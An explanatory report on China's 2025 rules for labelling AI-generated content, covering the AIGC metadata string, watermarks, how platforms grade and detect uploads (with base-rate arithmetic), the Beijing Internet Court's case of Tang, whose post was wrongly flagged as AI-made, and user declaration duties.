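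A field trial on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, was designed to measure what people do with labelled content during ordinary use of the site. The registry entry for *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags* gives planned dates of 31 March to 30 April 2026. It lists clicks, likes, comments and saved posts from the site's own data as outcomes, along with a survey on how credible readers find the content.

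## Implicit labels in file metadata and watermarks

Article 5 of the CAC's 2025 Measures requires providers of AI generation services to write a record into the metadata of their output files. This is because visible labels, such as words in the corner of a picture, warn viewers but are easy for software to miss, and they don't have to name the company whose service made the content. A CAC official told reporters that the record gives platforms a convenient way to recognise synthetic content.

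The technical details are in the Labelling Standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025). Clause 6 lists what the record must contain, and Appendix E sets its format. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* suggests that such a standard can matter more to technology companies' compliance staff than the legal provisions do, because it answers their practical questions.

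The Measures define file metadata as information in the file's header, while the standard only requires it to be somewhere in the file. The standard's definition is easier to apply because some files, such as MP4 videos, can have their descriptive data at the end.

### The AIGC string

A picture fresh from an image generator might contain the following entry. The company and all the values are invented.

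```
{"AIGC":{"Label":"1","ContentProducer":"GenCo","ProduceID":"G-000417","ReservedCode1":"","ContentPropagator":"GenCo","PropagateID":"G-000417","ReservedCode2":""}}
```

The entry is in JSON, a text format that pairs names with values. It is about 160 characters long, so it adds almost nothing to the size of a picture of several megabytes. The name of the metadata field must include the letters AIGC, so a platform's software can search for them.

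| Field | Contents | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 1, 2 or 3, depending on how certain it is that the content is AI-generated | The generation provider, or a platform if the file arrives without a label |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the generation provider | The generation provider |
| ProduceID | The provider's own number for the item | The generation provider |
| ReservedCode1 | Optional data to protect the content and the label | The generation provider |
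| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the platform | The generation provider at first, then each platform |
| PropagateID | The platform's own number for the item | The generation provider at first, then each platform |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional data to protect the content and the label | The platform |

A Label value of 1 means that the content is AI-generated, 2 that it may be, and 3 that it is suspected to be. Article 6 of the Measures clarifies the difference between 2 and 3, because it uses the same three expressions for the notices that platforms show. A platform uses "may be" when a user has declared the content to be AI-generated, and "suspected" when only the platform's own detection points to AI. A generation provider knows where its output came from, so it writes 1.

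Appendix E also states that the characters in each value should mainly be unaccented letters, digits and ordinary punctuation. A company can use a code instead of its name, and many have good reason to because Chinese names don't fit this limit well.

### One picture on two platforms

Suppose Zhao uses GenCo's app to make a picture of a collapsed bridge, downloads it and posts it on a platform called ShareOne. A stranger saves the picture from ShareOne and posts it on another platform, ShareTwo. If both platforms follow the rules and leave the label in the files people save, its fields change as follows.

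| Field | After export from GenCo | After upload to ShareOne | After repost on ShareTwo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ContentProducer | GenCo | GenCo | GenCo |
| ProduceID | G-000417 | G-000417 | G-000417 |
| ReservedCode1 | (empty) | (empty) | (empty) |
| ContentPropagator | GenCo | ShareOne | ShareTwo |
| PropagateID | G-000417 | S1-88213 | S2-5590 |
| ReservedCode2 | (empty) | (empty) | (empty) |

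Under a note in Appendix E, a generation provider copies its own details into the platform fields when it first writes the label, so GenCo's name and number appear twice after export. Software can then usually tell whether a file has come straight from the generator. If one company used the same code for its chatbot and its social network, the two names would still match after an upload, and only the numbers would differ.

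If Zhao posts a screenshot instead of the original file, ShareOne finds no label. It writes a new one with the value 2 if she declares the picture synthetic, or 3 if she doesn't but the platform's software finds traces of AI. ShareOne can fill in its own name and number, but it doesn't know that the picture came from GenCo, and Appendix E has no rule for what a platform should then put in the two producer fields. A label with the value 2 or 3 may therefore identify the platform but not the generator.

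### One label per file

ShareOne's name disappears from the file after the repost on ShareTwo. Clause 6 allows only one metadata label per file, and the label has room for only one platform. In the article that Geopolitechs translated, CAC bureau head Yu Yonghe explains that recording every platform that shared the file would make tracing more effective but would also raise the cost of transmitting, storing and processing files. The CAC decided to keep only the last platform.

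An investigator who has ShareTwo's copy of the bridge picture can therefore ask GenCo who generated it and ShareTwo who posted it, but the file no longer shows that the picture was ever on ShareOne. If Zhao captioned it there as a joke and the stranger reposted it as news, her caption would clear her, but the investigator couldn't trace it from the file. ShareTwo could save the old values in its own database before overwriting them, but the standard doesn't require this.

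CFEII, an electronics industry federation, has tried to fill this gap with *Labeling management capability requirements for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), a standard that companies such as Huawei Cloud, iFlytek and Kuaishou helped to draft. It calls on generation providers and platforms to be able to back up labels and record the chain of transmission, and recommends a central database for these records. This would store the history on company servers, so it would not make the file larger. But the standard is voluntary, and an investigator would still need to know which companies to ask.

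The limit of one label also causes problems when someone uses two AI tools. If Zhao generates a portrait with GenCo and uses a second company's app to turn it into a talking video, the second company is also a generation provider and has to label the video. Because there is only one ContentProducer field, GenCo's name will probably be lost. The standard doesn't specify which company to name, or how to label a video edited from clips made by five different generators.

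### What the reserved fields can prove

The AIGC string is plain text, and many free programs can edit metadata. Article 10 of the Measures bans malicious tampering, but a platform that reads an unprotected string can't tell whether somebody has changed it. Companies can use the two reserved fields to protect their labels.

Appendix F of the standard gives one example, in which a generation provider uses a hash algorithm to "digitally sign" the metadata. The provider puts the resulting 40-character string, e862483430d978cbf828b8b24296ef9328d843a0, in ReservedCode1.

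This description mixes two techniques, hashing and digital signatures. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from data, and changing even one letter of the data gives a completely different code. A digital signature also requires a secret key. Only the key's owner can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The 40 characters represent 160 bits, the length of a code from SHA-1, an old hash function that cryptographers no longer consider secure. Most digital signatures are longer, so the example looks more like a hash, possibly one that also uses a secret key.

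| Contents of the reserved field | Who can check it | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hash | Anyone who knows the method | The label has no accidental damage, though a forger could have calculated a new hash |
| Hash made with a secret key | Only those who have the key | Someone with the key produced the label |
| Digital signature | Anyone with the public key | The owner of the secret key produced the label |

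None of these shows whether a picture is misleading or who asked for it. The signature in the standard's example also covers only the metadata, so it would still match if someone moved the complete label to a different picture.

A guide dated 28 August 2025 from TC260, the committee that drafts cybersecurity standards, describes how to bind a label to its content with a hash or a content fingerprint, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Cybersecurity Protection for AI-Generated Synthetic Content Identification Metadata* (2025). An ordinary file hash changes when an app compresses a picture, but a fingerprint calculated from what the picture looks like can stay nearly the same, so it is more useful on platforms that compress all images.

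The guide puts the protective data under the name "SecurityData". Only the type and version are mandatory. The binding is optional, as are the two entries for security data, one of which holds data the public can verify and the other data it can't. A company can therefore follow the guide and still produce labels that nobody else can check.

To check GenCo's signature, ShareTwo needs GenCo's public key and assurance that the key belongs to GenCo, but neither the Measures nor the standard sets up a shared list of keys. A bigger weakness is that the fields are optional. ReservedCode1 is empty in many legitimate files, so a platform can't treat an empty field as suspicious, and a forger can leave it empty. A signature also doesn't help if the whole label is missing.

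### Guides on provider codes and file formats

Appendix E sets the text of the label, but it doesn't define the codes that companies may use instead of names or specify where the label belongs in a JPEG or MP4 file. TC260 covered both in voluntary practice guides.

The committee adopted a guide on codes on 14 March 2025, after a consultation of about two weeks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guidelines on coding rules* (2025). The codes identify generation providers and platforms. Without common codes, the same company might appear as "Tencent", as 腾讯 and under its full registered name, and software would have to match the three names.

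Six more guides followed on 28 August. Four cover text, image, audio and video files, one covers protecting metadata, and one covers detecting synthetic content, according to MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025). Companies had seen drafts in June, but they had four days to adjust to any changes in the final versions before the Measures took effect.

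For images, the guide covers JPEG, PNG, GIF, TIFF, WebP and HEIC, the usual format for iPhone photos. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* (2025) describes the general method, which uses XMP, an international metadata standard that photo software already supports. The guide specifies where the entry goes in each format and includes sample Python code.

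It also allows alternatives, such as a comment field in EXIF, the metadata that cameras write, so a platform has to check at least two places to catch every label in a JPEG. Since the guides aren't binding, a provider could put a correct string somewhere else. The file would seem to comply with Appendix E, which only requires AIGC in the field's name, but a platform might never find the label.

The video guide covers MP4, MOV, AVI, MKV, WebM and FLV and specifies XMP for other formats. Its examples use the free programs ffmpeg and exiftool, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Video Content* (2025). A small developer can therefore add the label without buying software, which supports the CAC's argument that adding metadata is cheap.

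According to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 opened consultation on Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Text* (2025), the draft guide on text covered Word and similar office documents, PDF, Markdown and two Chinese document formats, UOF and OFD. These are all file formats, so the guide doesn't help with an answer that someone copies out of a chat window.

This affects a large share of AI output. In the first four months, the major generation services labelled more than 150 billion items but delivered only a little over 1 billion labelled files to users, according to Yu's preliminary figures. The figures don't separate explicit labels from implicit ones, but they suggest that most labelled content never leaves the service as a file. People can still copy the text by hand.

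In February 2026, Yu listed guides for AI agents and digital humans as work still to be done. An agent that writes a report, makes the charts and posts both online could be a difficult case, because models from several companies may have contributed to a single file.

### Why watermarks remained optional

Yu acknowledges that the industry widely regards watermarking as a robust kind of implicit label. The standard permits watermarks but sets no requirements for them, according to Appendix A, where they appear inside a dashed box. The voluntary guide of 2023 went further and included minimum figures for watermarks in images, audio and video.

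The CAC cited cost and technical difficulty as its reasons for not requiring watermarks, and the difficulty is mostly for platforms. A small forum can read every provider's metadata with one short program, but without a common watermarking method, it would have to run dozens of detectors on every upload, and each can make mistakes. Providers would also have to give their detectors to thousands of websites, which would help anyone studying how to defeat the watermarks.

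Hidden marks are even harder to use in text, and not only in short answers. The mark is a pattern of word choices, so rewriting a paragraph changes it. Favouring certain words to create the pattern can also make the text worse, for example in a contract where only one term is correct.

The law therefore requires the weaker mark. This choice is defensible, since a fragile label that every platform can read may catch more content than a durable one that only its maker can read. The two also work well together. A platform with GenCo's detector could use a watermark containing GenCo's name and the item number to restore the metadata after a screenshot.

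### How labels fare in ordinary use

The metadata label stays in place when people copy the file unchanged, but many everyday actions change the file. Taking a screenshot, converting the file to another format, exporting it from editing software or uploading it to another platform can remove the metadata completely, according to OCPL.

Platforms are best able to prevent metadata loss when files are uploaded. They commonly compress pictures and videos to save space, and compression software may discard the metadata unless configured to keep it. A platform can avoid the loss by reading the AIGC string before compressing the file and writing the updated string into the new version. The CFEII standard recommends that companies be able to carry labels across formats, platforms and operating systems. If a label can't be moved intact, they should be able to repair it, add a new one, record the failure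 or notify those concerned.

Watermarks often survive a screenshot, but OCPL notes that strong enough JPEG compression can damage or destroy an invisible watermark while the picture still looks much the same. A picture forwarded from app to app may be compressed many times.

OCPL's account is good evidence that labels get lost, but it doesn't measure how often this happens to ordinary posts on Chinese platforms. The rate depends on how people share content. It could be low where most users upload files directly from the AI app, and very high in a chat group where everyone shares screenshots.

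The Labelling Standard sets no minimum durability for implicit labels. A provider complies by writing the metadata string correctly, even if the next app that opens the file deletes it.

### Content Credentials and the EU AI Act

Outside China, many companies use Content Credentials, a voluntary standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Like China's system, it relies mainly on metadata, but digital signatures are a core part of its design, while in China they are optional. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) introduces a white paper on using the credentials to identify both synthetic and non-synthetic content and to show how far AI contributed. The Chinese string can't do either, because it has no value to indicate a real photograph or one with a small AI edit. According to the US Department of Defense's *Content Credentials*,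 the C2PA specification was expected to become an international standard, ISO 22144.

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable, detectable way. Unlike the Chinese rules, it has no exception in practice for the text of chatbot answers, and it doesn't prescribe a single string for all providers. OCPL, writing in mid-2026, gave August 2026 as the start date for Article 50 and noted that the accompanying code of practice covers error rates and robustness but sets no numerical thresholds. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) found that existing techniques, including metadata and watermarks, did not fully meet the need in any of the four media.

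A company that sells the same image generator in Shanghai and Paris may therefore need several marks in one file. Linklaters warns that the lack of common international rules could raise costs for such companies. Clause 6 may also create a legal problem, because a Content Credential that identifies a picture as AI-generated arguably counts as a second implicit label in the metadata. The clause's limit on implicit labels is more naturally read as applying only to AIGC strings, but the standard doesn't make this explicit.

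Item numbers are another obstacle. The IPTC, the news industry's standards body, points out in *China and Spain introduce AI generated content labelling requirements* that there is no globally recognised way to identify individual pieces of content by number. GenCo's number G-000417 is unique only within GenCo, so it is of little use without the company's name.

### From a picture to a person

The AIGC string has no field for the user. A stranger who opens the metadata of the bridge picture learns that it came from GenCo, but not that Zhao made it. GenCo can trace the picture to her real-name account by looking up the item number in its logs. AGORA's translation of the Deep Synthesis Provisions lists phone numbers, identity card numbers, the codes of registered organisations and the state's online identity service as ways to verify users.

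ShareTwo can likewise use PropagateID to find the person who posted the picture there. The authorities can therefore trace the file to both the person who generated the picture and the person who last published it.

Supporters regard this as one of the system's main benefits. Yu argues that it has left less room for false information and mentions other uses, such as settling who owns a work, exposing forged evidence in court and stopping customers from claiming refunds with faked photos. The design also gives users some privacy, because ordinary viewers and rival platforms see a company name and a number, and only that company can link the number to an account.

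In SiliconANGLE (2025), Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, asked whether the labels were "aimed at users, or more for the government and its branches." Implicit labels aren't aimed at ordinary users, who rarely look at metadata. But platforms use these labels to warn users, so users benefit as well as the government.

The case against traceability is strongest for lawful content that someone in power dislikes. Police could already ask a platform who had posted a picture, because accounts on Chinese platforms are also tied to real identities. They identified Xu, who had spread the false gambling story, months before the string became mandatory. The label gives them a more direct way to find the person who *made* the content. If Zhao draws a cartoon of a local official with GenCo and sends it to one friend, and the friend's cousin posts it, police could trace the file to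 Zhao even though she never published it. People who know this may decide not to make such cartoons.

Investigators still have to get her name from GenCo, but the string lets them do so with a single query. GenCo would keep the same log without the string, but investigators would first have to find out which of more than a thousand registered services had made the picture, and then search its records for a match.

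Zhao's privacy also depends on details that the standard leaves to GenCo. Each ProduceID must be unique, but nothing in Appendix E prevents a company from including an account number in it. If the ProduceID of every picture from Zhao's account began with the same eight digits, anyone could group her pictures without GenCo's help. A random number would avoid this and work just as well for the platforms.

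Unsigned labels carry a further risk for users. Someone could copy the name and number from Zhao's bridge picture into a far more damaging one, which would then be traced to her account. GenCo could clear her if it had kept a copy or fingerprint of the original to compare. If it had kept only the number and the account, its log would seem to show that she made the damaging picture.

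## How platforms check and grade uploaded content

An investigator can use the item number in a picture's metadata to trace it to GenCo's logs, but people scrolling through Douyin don't see that number. Article 6 of the 2025 Measures requires platforms to display a visible notice next to posts whose metadata contains this kind of record. It also covers uploads without such metadata, which platforms can judge only by what the user declares or what their own software detects.

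### Three grades of certainty

A platform first checks each upload's metadata for an implicit label. If it finds none, it checks whether the user has made a declaration, and if the user hasn't, it uses detection.

| What the platform finds | What the notice tells viewers | Label value in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata that clearly identifies the content as synthetic | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
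| No implicit label, but a declaration from the user | The content may be AI-generated | 2 |
| No implicit label or declaration, but an explicit label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated | 3 |
| None of these | No notice | No label |

Whichever notice it shows, the platform also writes its own name or code and a number for the post into the metadata.

The Measures don't give reasons for the grades, but the grades seem to reflect how reliable each source is. A platform can't verify a user's declaration, and some declarations will be false. For example, someone who regrets posting real footage of a factory fire might call it AI-generated to avoid trouble.

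This order has some odd results. Suppose Zhao screenshots her bridge picture, with the words "AI-generated" still visible in the corner, and posts it without a declaration. The screenshot has no metadata, so the platform must rely on software that reads the words in the picture. Under Article 6 it then marks the picture only as *suspected*, even though viewers can see the label. The caution makes some sense, since anyone can add those words to a real photograph.

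Metadata also overrides what the user says about a file. If Zhao uploads the original file and insists that it is a photograph, the platform must still show the most definite notice. But a photographer who removes a lamp post with an AI editing tool could get the same notice on an otherwise genuine picture. Metadata can also be forged. If someone copied an AIGC string into a real photo of a collapsed bridge, every platform that follows the rules would tell viewers that the photo is synthetic.

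Posts that people type or paste into a text box have no file metadata, so platforms can mark them as possible or suspected AI content but never as definite AI content, even when their origin is certain.

Article 6 also doesn't cover files that already carry a label with the value 2 or 3. Suppose ShareOne marks Zhao's screenshot as suspected and a stranger reposts the file on ShareTwo. The rule for definite content doesn't apply, because the metadata doesn't "clearly" identify the picture as synthetic. The rules for the two weaker grades don't apply either, because they cover only files in which the platform finds no implicit label. ShareTwo's sensible course is to keep the value that ShareOne wrote under the Labelling Standard and show the matching notice.

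### What four platforms introduced in September 2025

Weibo and Xiaohongshu announced their changes on Friday 29 August, and Douyin and WeChat followed on Monday 1 September, the day the Measures took effect, according to SiliconANGLE's *China's top social media platforms take steps to comply* (2025).

| Platform | What users do | What the platform does |
|---|---|---|
| Douyin | Label posts that contain AI-generated material | Checks metadata for the source, tags suspected content and adds hidden labels |
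| WeChat | Declare AI-generated content when they publish it | Adds visible or hidden labels with automated tools |
| Weibo | Tag their own posts | Lets other users report "unlabelled AI content" |
| Xiaohongshu | Follow a three-step guide to tagging | Reserves the right to add explicit and implicit labels to AI content it detects |

Douyin's version is the closest to the procedure in Article 6. MLex's *Douyin, WeChat among major Chinese platforms to roll out AI labels* (2025) reported that Douyin had launched two functions for tagging posts. According to the AI-generated digest that Caixin publishes with its article, Douyin puts a cautionary tag on suspected AI-generated content and has required AI labels and real-name registration for virtual humans since 2023.

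Anyone who posts on a WeChat public account has to indicate whether the video, image or text is AI-generated and choose a category for it, such as news, entertainment or personal opinion, according to The Decoder's *WeChat rolls out AI labeling rules in China*. WeChat also told users to judge unlabelled content for themselves. This is good advice, because AI-generated content can go unlabelled if the metadata is lost, the user doesn't declare it and the software doesn't detect it.

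Xiaohongshu reserves the right to add a notice to an undeclared post when it detects traces of AI, but Article 6 requires platforms to do so.

Engadget's *Chinese social media platforms roll out labels for AI-generated material* also describes Weibo's report button, which adds a source of evidence that Article 6 doesn't mention. Another user's complaint is not a trace of AI in the content, so it shouldn't be enough by itself for a "suspected" notice, but Weibo could use it to decide which posts to check more carefully.

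Companies that run AI generators were also making changes. Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao announced explicit and implicit labels for its text, images and videos on the Sunday, and the AI developer SenseTime offered partners software interfaces and documentation for adding labels. Platforms benefit directly because the metadata check detects only labels that a generator has written into the metadata.

These announcements describe functions but include no data on how well they work. A test outside China suggests that results can vary a lot. A journalist at Indicator, a publication about digital deception, made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI for an audit in March 2026 and posted them on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. All five platforms had promised to label synthetic content, but the journalist found the results "inconsistent and often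 underwhelming". LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC's summary. Whether viewers saw a label therefore depended on the combination of generator and platform. China's single mandatory string should reduce this problem among Chinese companies.

### The app-store check

The check required by Article 7 takes place before people can download an app, and is meant to catch AI generators that don't label their output. When a developer submits an app for review, the app store must ask whether the app offers an AI generation service. If the developer answers yes, the store must check the material on how the app labels content.

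The article's main benefit may be that honest developers who have never heard of the labelling rules will learn of them when they fill in a store's forms. A small company can easily overlook a CAC notice, but it has to complete those forms to get into the store.

A developer who answers no faces little further scrutiny, because Article 7 does not require the store to test the app. Some developers will answer no in good faith. For example, the maker of a photo editor that replaces grey skies with blue ones may consider the app a filter rather than a generation service.

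The Measures also don't specify what the material should contain. A store that accepts a written description of the labelling system has arguably complied, although it could learn much more by asking for one sample file and searching it for the AIGC string, which would take seconds.

After the check, a developer can switch on an image generator from its own servers without sending the store a new version. Website-based generators never go through a store. Still, Article 7 takes little effort to apply, and each app that starts writing metadata because of it reduces the number of files that platforms have to judge by detection.

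### What detection involves

Software can look for two things. One is an explicit label in the content, such as the words AI生成 in the corner of a video or a spoken notice at the start of a recording. Text and speech recognition detect these labels fairly well unless someone has cropped or trimmed them out.

"Other traces" are much harder to detect. A platform usually looks for them with a classifier, a program trained on many examples of synthetic and genuine content to score new items. For text, the score may depend on how predictable each word is from the words before it. For images, the classifier may look for noise patterns that a camera sensor would not produce. For video, it may compare neighbouring frames for flicker or check whether lip movements match the sound.

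The platform then has to choose a threshold. Lowering it catches more synthetic content but also flags more genuine work. Describing a detector's performance therefore takes at least two figures: the share of synthetic items it catches and the share of genuine items it wrongly flags. A single accuracy figure can be badly misleading. For example, if 1% of uploads are synthetic, a program that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

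A classifier can miss AI-generated content if compression erases the fine patterns it relies on, or if a new image generator leaves traces it wasn't trained to detect. Short texts are hard to classify because they contain little evidence. A classifier can also wrongly flag genuine content. A person who writes neat, general advice may sound like a chatbot, and a phone that sharpens every photo with AI may leave traces in pictures of real events.

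A watermark avoids much of this guesswork because the detector looks for a signal that someone deliberately added. Google's SynthID works this way. It came before the detectors that Meta, TikTok and others introduced around the summer of 2026, according to the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026). But SynthID can't identify content from a generator that doesn't use it.

People make similar mistakes without software. The American musician Lee Neitzel asked 210 strangers to review a new version of a song first released in 2010. About 10% of the responses mentioned AI, and some listeners doubted that he had made the song himself, as the music outlet 音乐先声 reports in *当“疑似AI”成为原罪，音乐人如何自证清白？* (2026). Some of the reports made through Weibo's new button will probably be about human work.

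### Ten million uploads

In an example with invented numbers, a platform receives 10 million uploads in a day, and its detector catches 95% of synthetic items and wrongly flags 2% of genuine ones. The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on how much of the content is synthetic.

| Share of uploads that are synthetic | Synthetic items flagged | Genuine items flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
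|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750,000 | 100,000 | 2% |
| 10% | 950,000 | 180,000 | 16% |
| 1% | 95,000 | 198,000 | 68% |

The detector is the same in every row. When synthetic content is rare, the platform has so many genuine items that even 2% of them outnumber the fakes. In general, if *p* is the share of uploads that are synthetic, *c* the share of these that the detector catches and *f* the share of genuine items it wrongly flags, then

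share of flags that are wrong = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *cp*].

With these figures for the detector, half of all flags are wrong when about 2% of the uploads are synthetic.

A platform that wants to avoid accusing honest users gains much more from flagging fewer genuine items than from catching the last few fakes. The formula shows this in the 1% case, where a detector that caught every synthetic item would still be wrong in 66% of its flags. If the platform instead cut the rate of wrong flags on genuine items from 2% to 0.2%, only 17% of flags would be wrong.

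The order of checks in Article 6 makes this harder. In the 10% case, if the platform has already identified 800,000 of the million synthetic items from metadata or declarations, only 200,000 synthetic items and 9 million genuine ones go to the detector. It correctly flags 190,000 and wrongly flags 180,000, so 49% of the "suspected" notices are wrong, up from 16%. The number of wrong flags hasn't changed, but as implicit labels and declarations improve, a larger share of the notices that depend on detection will be wrong unless the detector improves too.

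The share of uploads that are AI-generated varies enormously between services. Deezer, a French music streaming company, disclosed in July 2026 that it was receiving about 90,000 fully AI-generated songs a day, and that they had made up more than half of new uploads at the peak in June. The hypothetical detector's flags on those uploads would rarely be wrong. But the AI songs accounted for only 1% to 3% of plays, 音乐先声 reports. If they had 2% of plays, and the detector's mistakes were unrelated to a song's popularity, about half of all plays of flagged songs would be of human-made music. A platform could therefore truthfully claim that 98% of its flags on new songs were correct, even though listeners often saw flags on human-made music.

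A wrong notice is irritating but fairly easy for a platform to remove. The same error rate is much more serious when a flag leads to a hidden post or a suspended account.

### Tang's answer about learning to drive

*涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection of eight AI cases published by the Beijing Internet Court, includes the case of a user named Tang, who posted a text of just over 200 characters on an unnamed platform. Tang advised readers that a job while studying wouldn't earn them much but could open up new perspectives, and that anyone who planned to drive should learn during a long holiday, before they started full-time work and had too little time.

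The platform classified the text as containing unlabelled AI-generated content. It hid the text and barred Tang from posting for a day. Tang appealed to the platform without success, then sued for breach of contract, denying any use of AI.

The court accepted that the platform could moderate AI content. A community notice required creators to label it, and the court treated the notice as part of the contract with users. But the platform needed a reasonable basis for its decision, so the case depended on who had to prove what.

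The court said a user should normally offer some initial evidence of human authorship, such as drafts, originals or source files. Tang, however, had written the answer on the spot and had no such evidence. Because the platform controlled both the detection tool and the judgement based on its results, the court required it to give evidence or a reasonable explanation.

The platform made three attempts at this, none of which convinced the court:

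- It refused to explain how the tool worked because that would reveal technical secrets.
- It produced the official filing for its algorithm, but the court could not confirm that the filing had anything to do with the dispute.
- It relied on a human review, in which reviewers looked for very obvious signs of human emotion. The court found that this test had no scientific basis and little persuasive force.

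The test was poorly suited to this text because practical advice about driving lessons doesn't usually express much emotion, whoever writes it. Human review reduces wrong flags only if the reviewers have better evidence than the software, and here they seem to have been guessing.

The court ordered the platform to restore the answer and delete its record of the violation. The platform appealed, then withdrew the appeal, and the judgment took effect.

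Tang won because the platform couldn't justify its decision, and the court did not have to establish whether a person or an AI had written the answer. A photographer or novelist might find it harder to win under the same reasoning, since a court would probably expect to see the camera's original file or an early draft. Creators who worry about wrong flags therefore have good reason to keep their original files and drafts.

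The dispute also began before the 2025 Measures took effect on 1 September 2025, since the appeal was already over when the court published the case on 10 September. The platform went further with Tang than Article 6 requires, which is only a notice on suspected content. CCTV's *原创内容被判“AI生成未标识” 用户把平台告了* (2026) nevertheless introduces the case with the Measures and reports that platforms may lawfully limit the reach of unlabelled AI content, take it down or restrict the account. A platform may have such powers, but in Tang's case they came from its contract with users.

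It is less clear whether a user could sue over a "suspected" notice alone. The user could argue, as Tang did, that the platform had no factual basis for it. But the platform could reply that Article 6 requires it to show the notice whenever it detects traces of AI, and that "suspected" accurately describes a detector's result.

Other courts don't have to follow the ruling. China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* explains that typical cases offer guidance but aren't binding, and that those from this court may have limited authority unless the Supreme People's Court has also selected them. The Supreme People's Court had selected two of the eight cases, but not Tang's.

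The Beijing court is standing by its position. It published the case again in November 2026, and its summary, *平台认定用户发布内容为AI生成应当承担解释说明义务* (2026), states the rule more generally. Platforms should explain in language users can understand how the algorithm works and what users can do about mistakes, and they can't refuse simply by citing trade secrets. How much they must explain remains open. The court asks only for a "moderate" explanation, presumably because a full account of what a detector looks for would also help people evade it.

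### Where a user can complain

Article 6 has no appeal procedure, so a user who thinks a notice is wrong has to rely on the platform's general complaints system. Article 22 of the Algorithm Provisions requires that system to be convenient and effective, with clear steps and time limits for a reply. The voluntary CFEII standard also recommends that companies set up a feedback channel for labels and respond promptly to questions and complaints. If the platform rejects the appeal, the user can sue for breach of contract, as Tang did.

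That is a lot of trouble for a short post. A one-day suspension ends long before a court hears the case, so only an internal appeal can help in time, and only if someone looks at the evidence again. The American metalcore band Zao (unrelated to the face-swapping app) had worked with the distributor TuneCore for more than ten years when, in April 2026, TuneCore questioned whether the band had used AI on a new record. According to 音乐先声, the musicians at first couldn't reach a person who could explain the decision, and they published their recording sessions to clear their name.

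According to CCTV, Zhao Changxin, a vice-president of the Beijing Internet Court, has advised platforms to consult the public when they change their rules, give reasons for each measure, offer an easy way to appeal and review appeals promptly. Zhao also recommends that platforms start with a warning and move to restrictions or suspension only as the violation requires. This graduated approach would suit AI flags particularly well, since a "suspected" notice harms an honest user much less than a hidden post does.

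The court has a practical interest in better appeals because it is handling more disputes over platforms' penalties. It accepted 311 in 2024, 2,970 in 2025 and 6,909 in the first ten months of 2026, according to China National Radio's *平台删除未标识AI生成文章称“技术秘密无需向作者解释”* (2026). These figures include disputes over frozen shop payments and banned livestreamers, so they don't show that AI flags caused the increase. But the court applies similar reasoning across these disputes. In one, an online marketplace charged a merchant a penalty based on its own data model but couldn't explain how the model's results led to the penalty.

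### From single posts to whole accounts

By late 2026 Xiaohongshu was putting less weight on whether a post had a label. Liu Xing, who heads AI governance at the platform's trust and safety centre, said that the focus had moved in the second half of the year from requiring labels to judging whether people were misusing AI. 中国宁波网's *小红书披露：超18万篇AI虚假笔记被处置* (2026) gives the platform's figures for the year up to 27 November:

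| Type of misuse | Posts Xiaohongshu acted against |
|---|---|
| Impersonating celebrities with AI | 107,000 |
| Inventing experiences, such as trips or product tests | 38,000 |
| Running accounts with a false AI-made persona | 36,000 |
| Inflating traffic with mass-produced posts | 11,000 |

Article 6 is of limited help with most of these. A correct AI notice does not make an invented restaurant visit true, and Liu said that a label does not excuse it. Traffic inflation is even harder to see in a single post, because each text looks harmless on its own. One operator may run dozens or hundreds of accounts that publish similar AI-written texts on a fixed schedule and send readers to each other.

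Looking at accounts may also reduce the base-rate problem. One text of 200 characters gives a classifier very little evidence, but a hundred accounts posting near-identical texts at the same times leave evidence that doesn't depend on guessing who wrote them. Someone like Tang, with one answer about driving lessons, would be much less likely to fit that pattern.

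## What users must declare and when unlabelled copies are allowed

When a platform finds no implicit label in an upload, it must rely on what the user tells it. Article 10 of the CAC's 2025 Measures requires people who publish synthetic content on a platform to declare it and mark it with the platform's labelling function. In most apps, one tap could do both. The platform must provide the function and remind users to declare.

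The duty to declare covers more content than the duty to add an explicit label, because Article 10 applies whether or not the content could confuse the public. Users must declare AI-generated content even if the file still contains an AIGC string that the platform would find anyway.

Article 10 doesn't define "publish". Posting a video on a public Douyin account clearly counts, and sending a picture to one friend on WeChat probably doesn't. It's less clear whether posting in a group chat with 400 neighbours counts.

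The article also doesn't say whether users must know that the content is synthetic. If Zhao's aunt believes the picture of the collapsed bridge and reposts it to warn other drivers, she has published synthetic content without declaring it, because she doesn't know it is synthetic. An official would presumably leave her alone, but the platform's own checks are the only protection for her readers.

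Article 8 requires providers to explain in their user agreements how they label content and what the labels look like. They must also prompt users to read the labelling requirements carefully. The article refers to service providers in general, so GenCo and ShareOne both need such a clause.

User agreements are a weak way to inform people, since few read them, but they are more useful as contracts. In Tang's case, the court treated a platform's notice about AI labels as part of its contract with users. The Measures set no penalty for users who don't declare AI-generated content, so the agreement may be a platform's most practical basis for hiding the post or suspending the account.

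### Copies without an explicit label

Some customers need a picture without words in the corner, for example for a poster or a game. Article 9 allows a generation provider to supply one on three conditions:

- The user has asked for it.
- The user agreement makes clear that the user has to label the content and is responsible for how they use it.
- The provider keeps logs for at least six months, including information on who received the copy.

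The provider "may" supply the unlabelled copy, so GenCo can refuse, or offer unlabelled copies only to business customers. Article 9 doesn't require users to give a reason or GenCo to check one.

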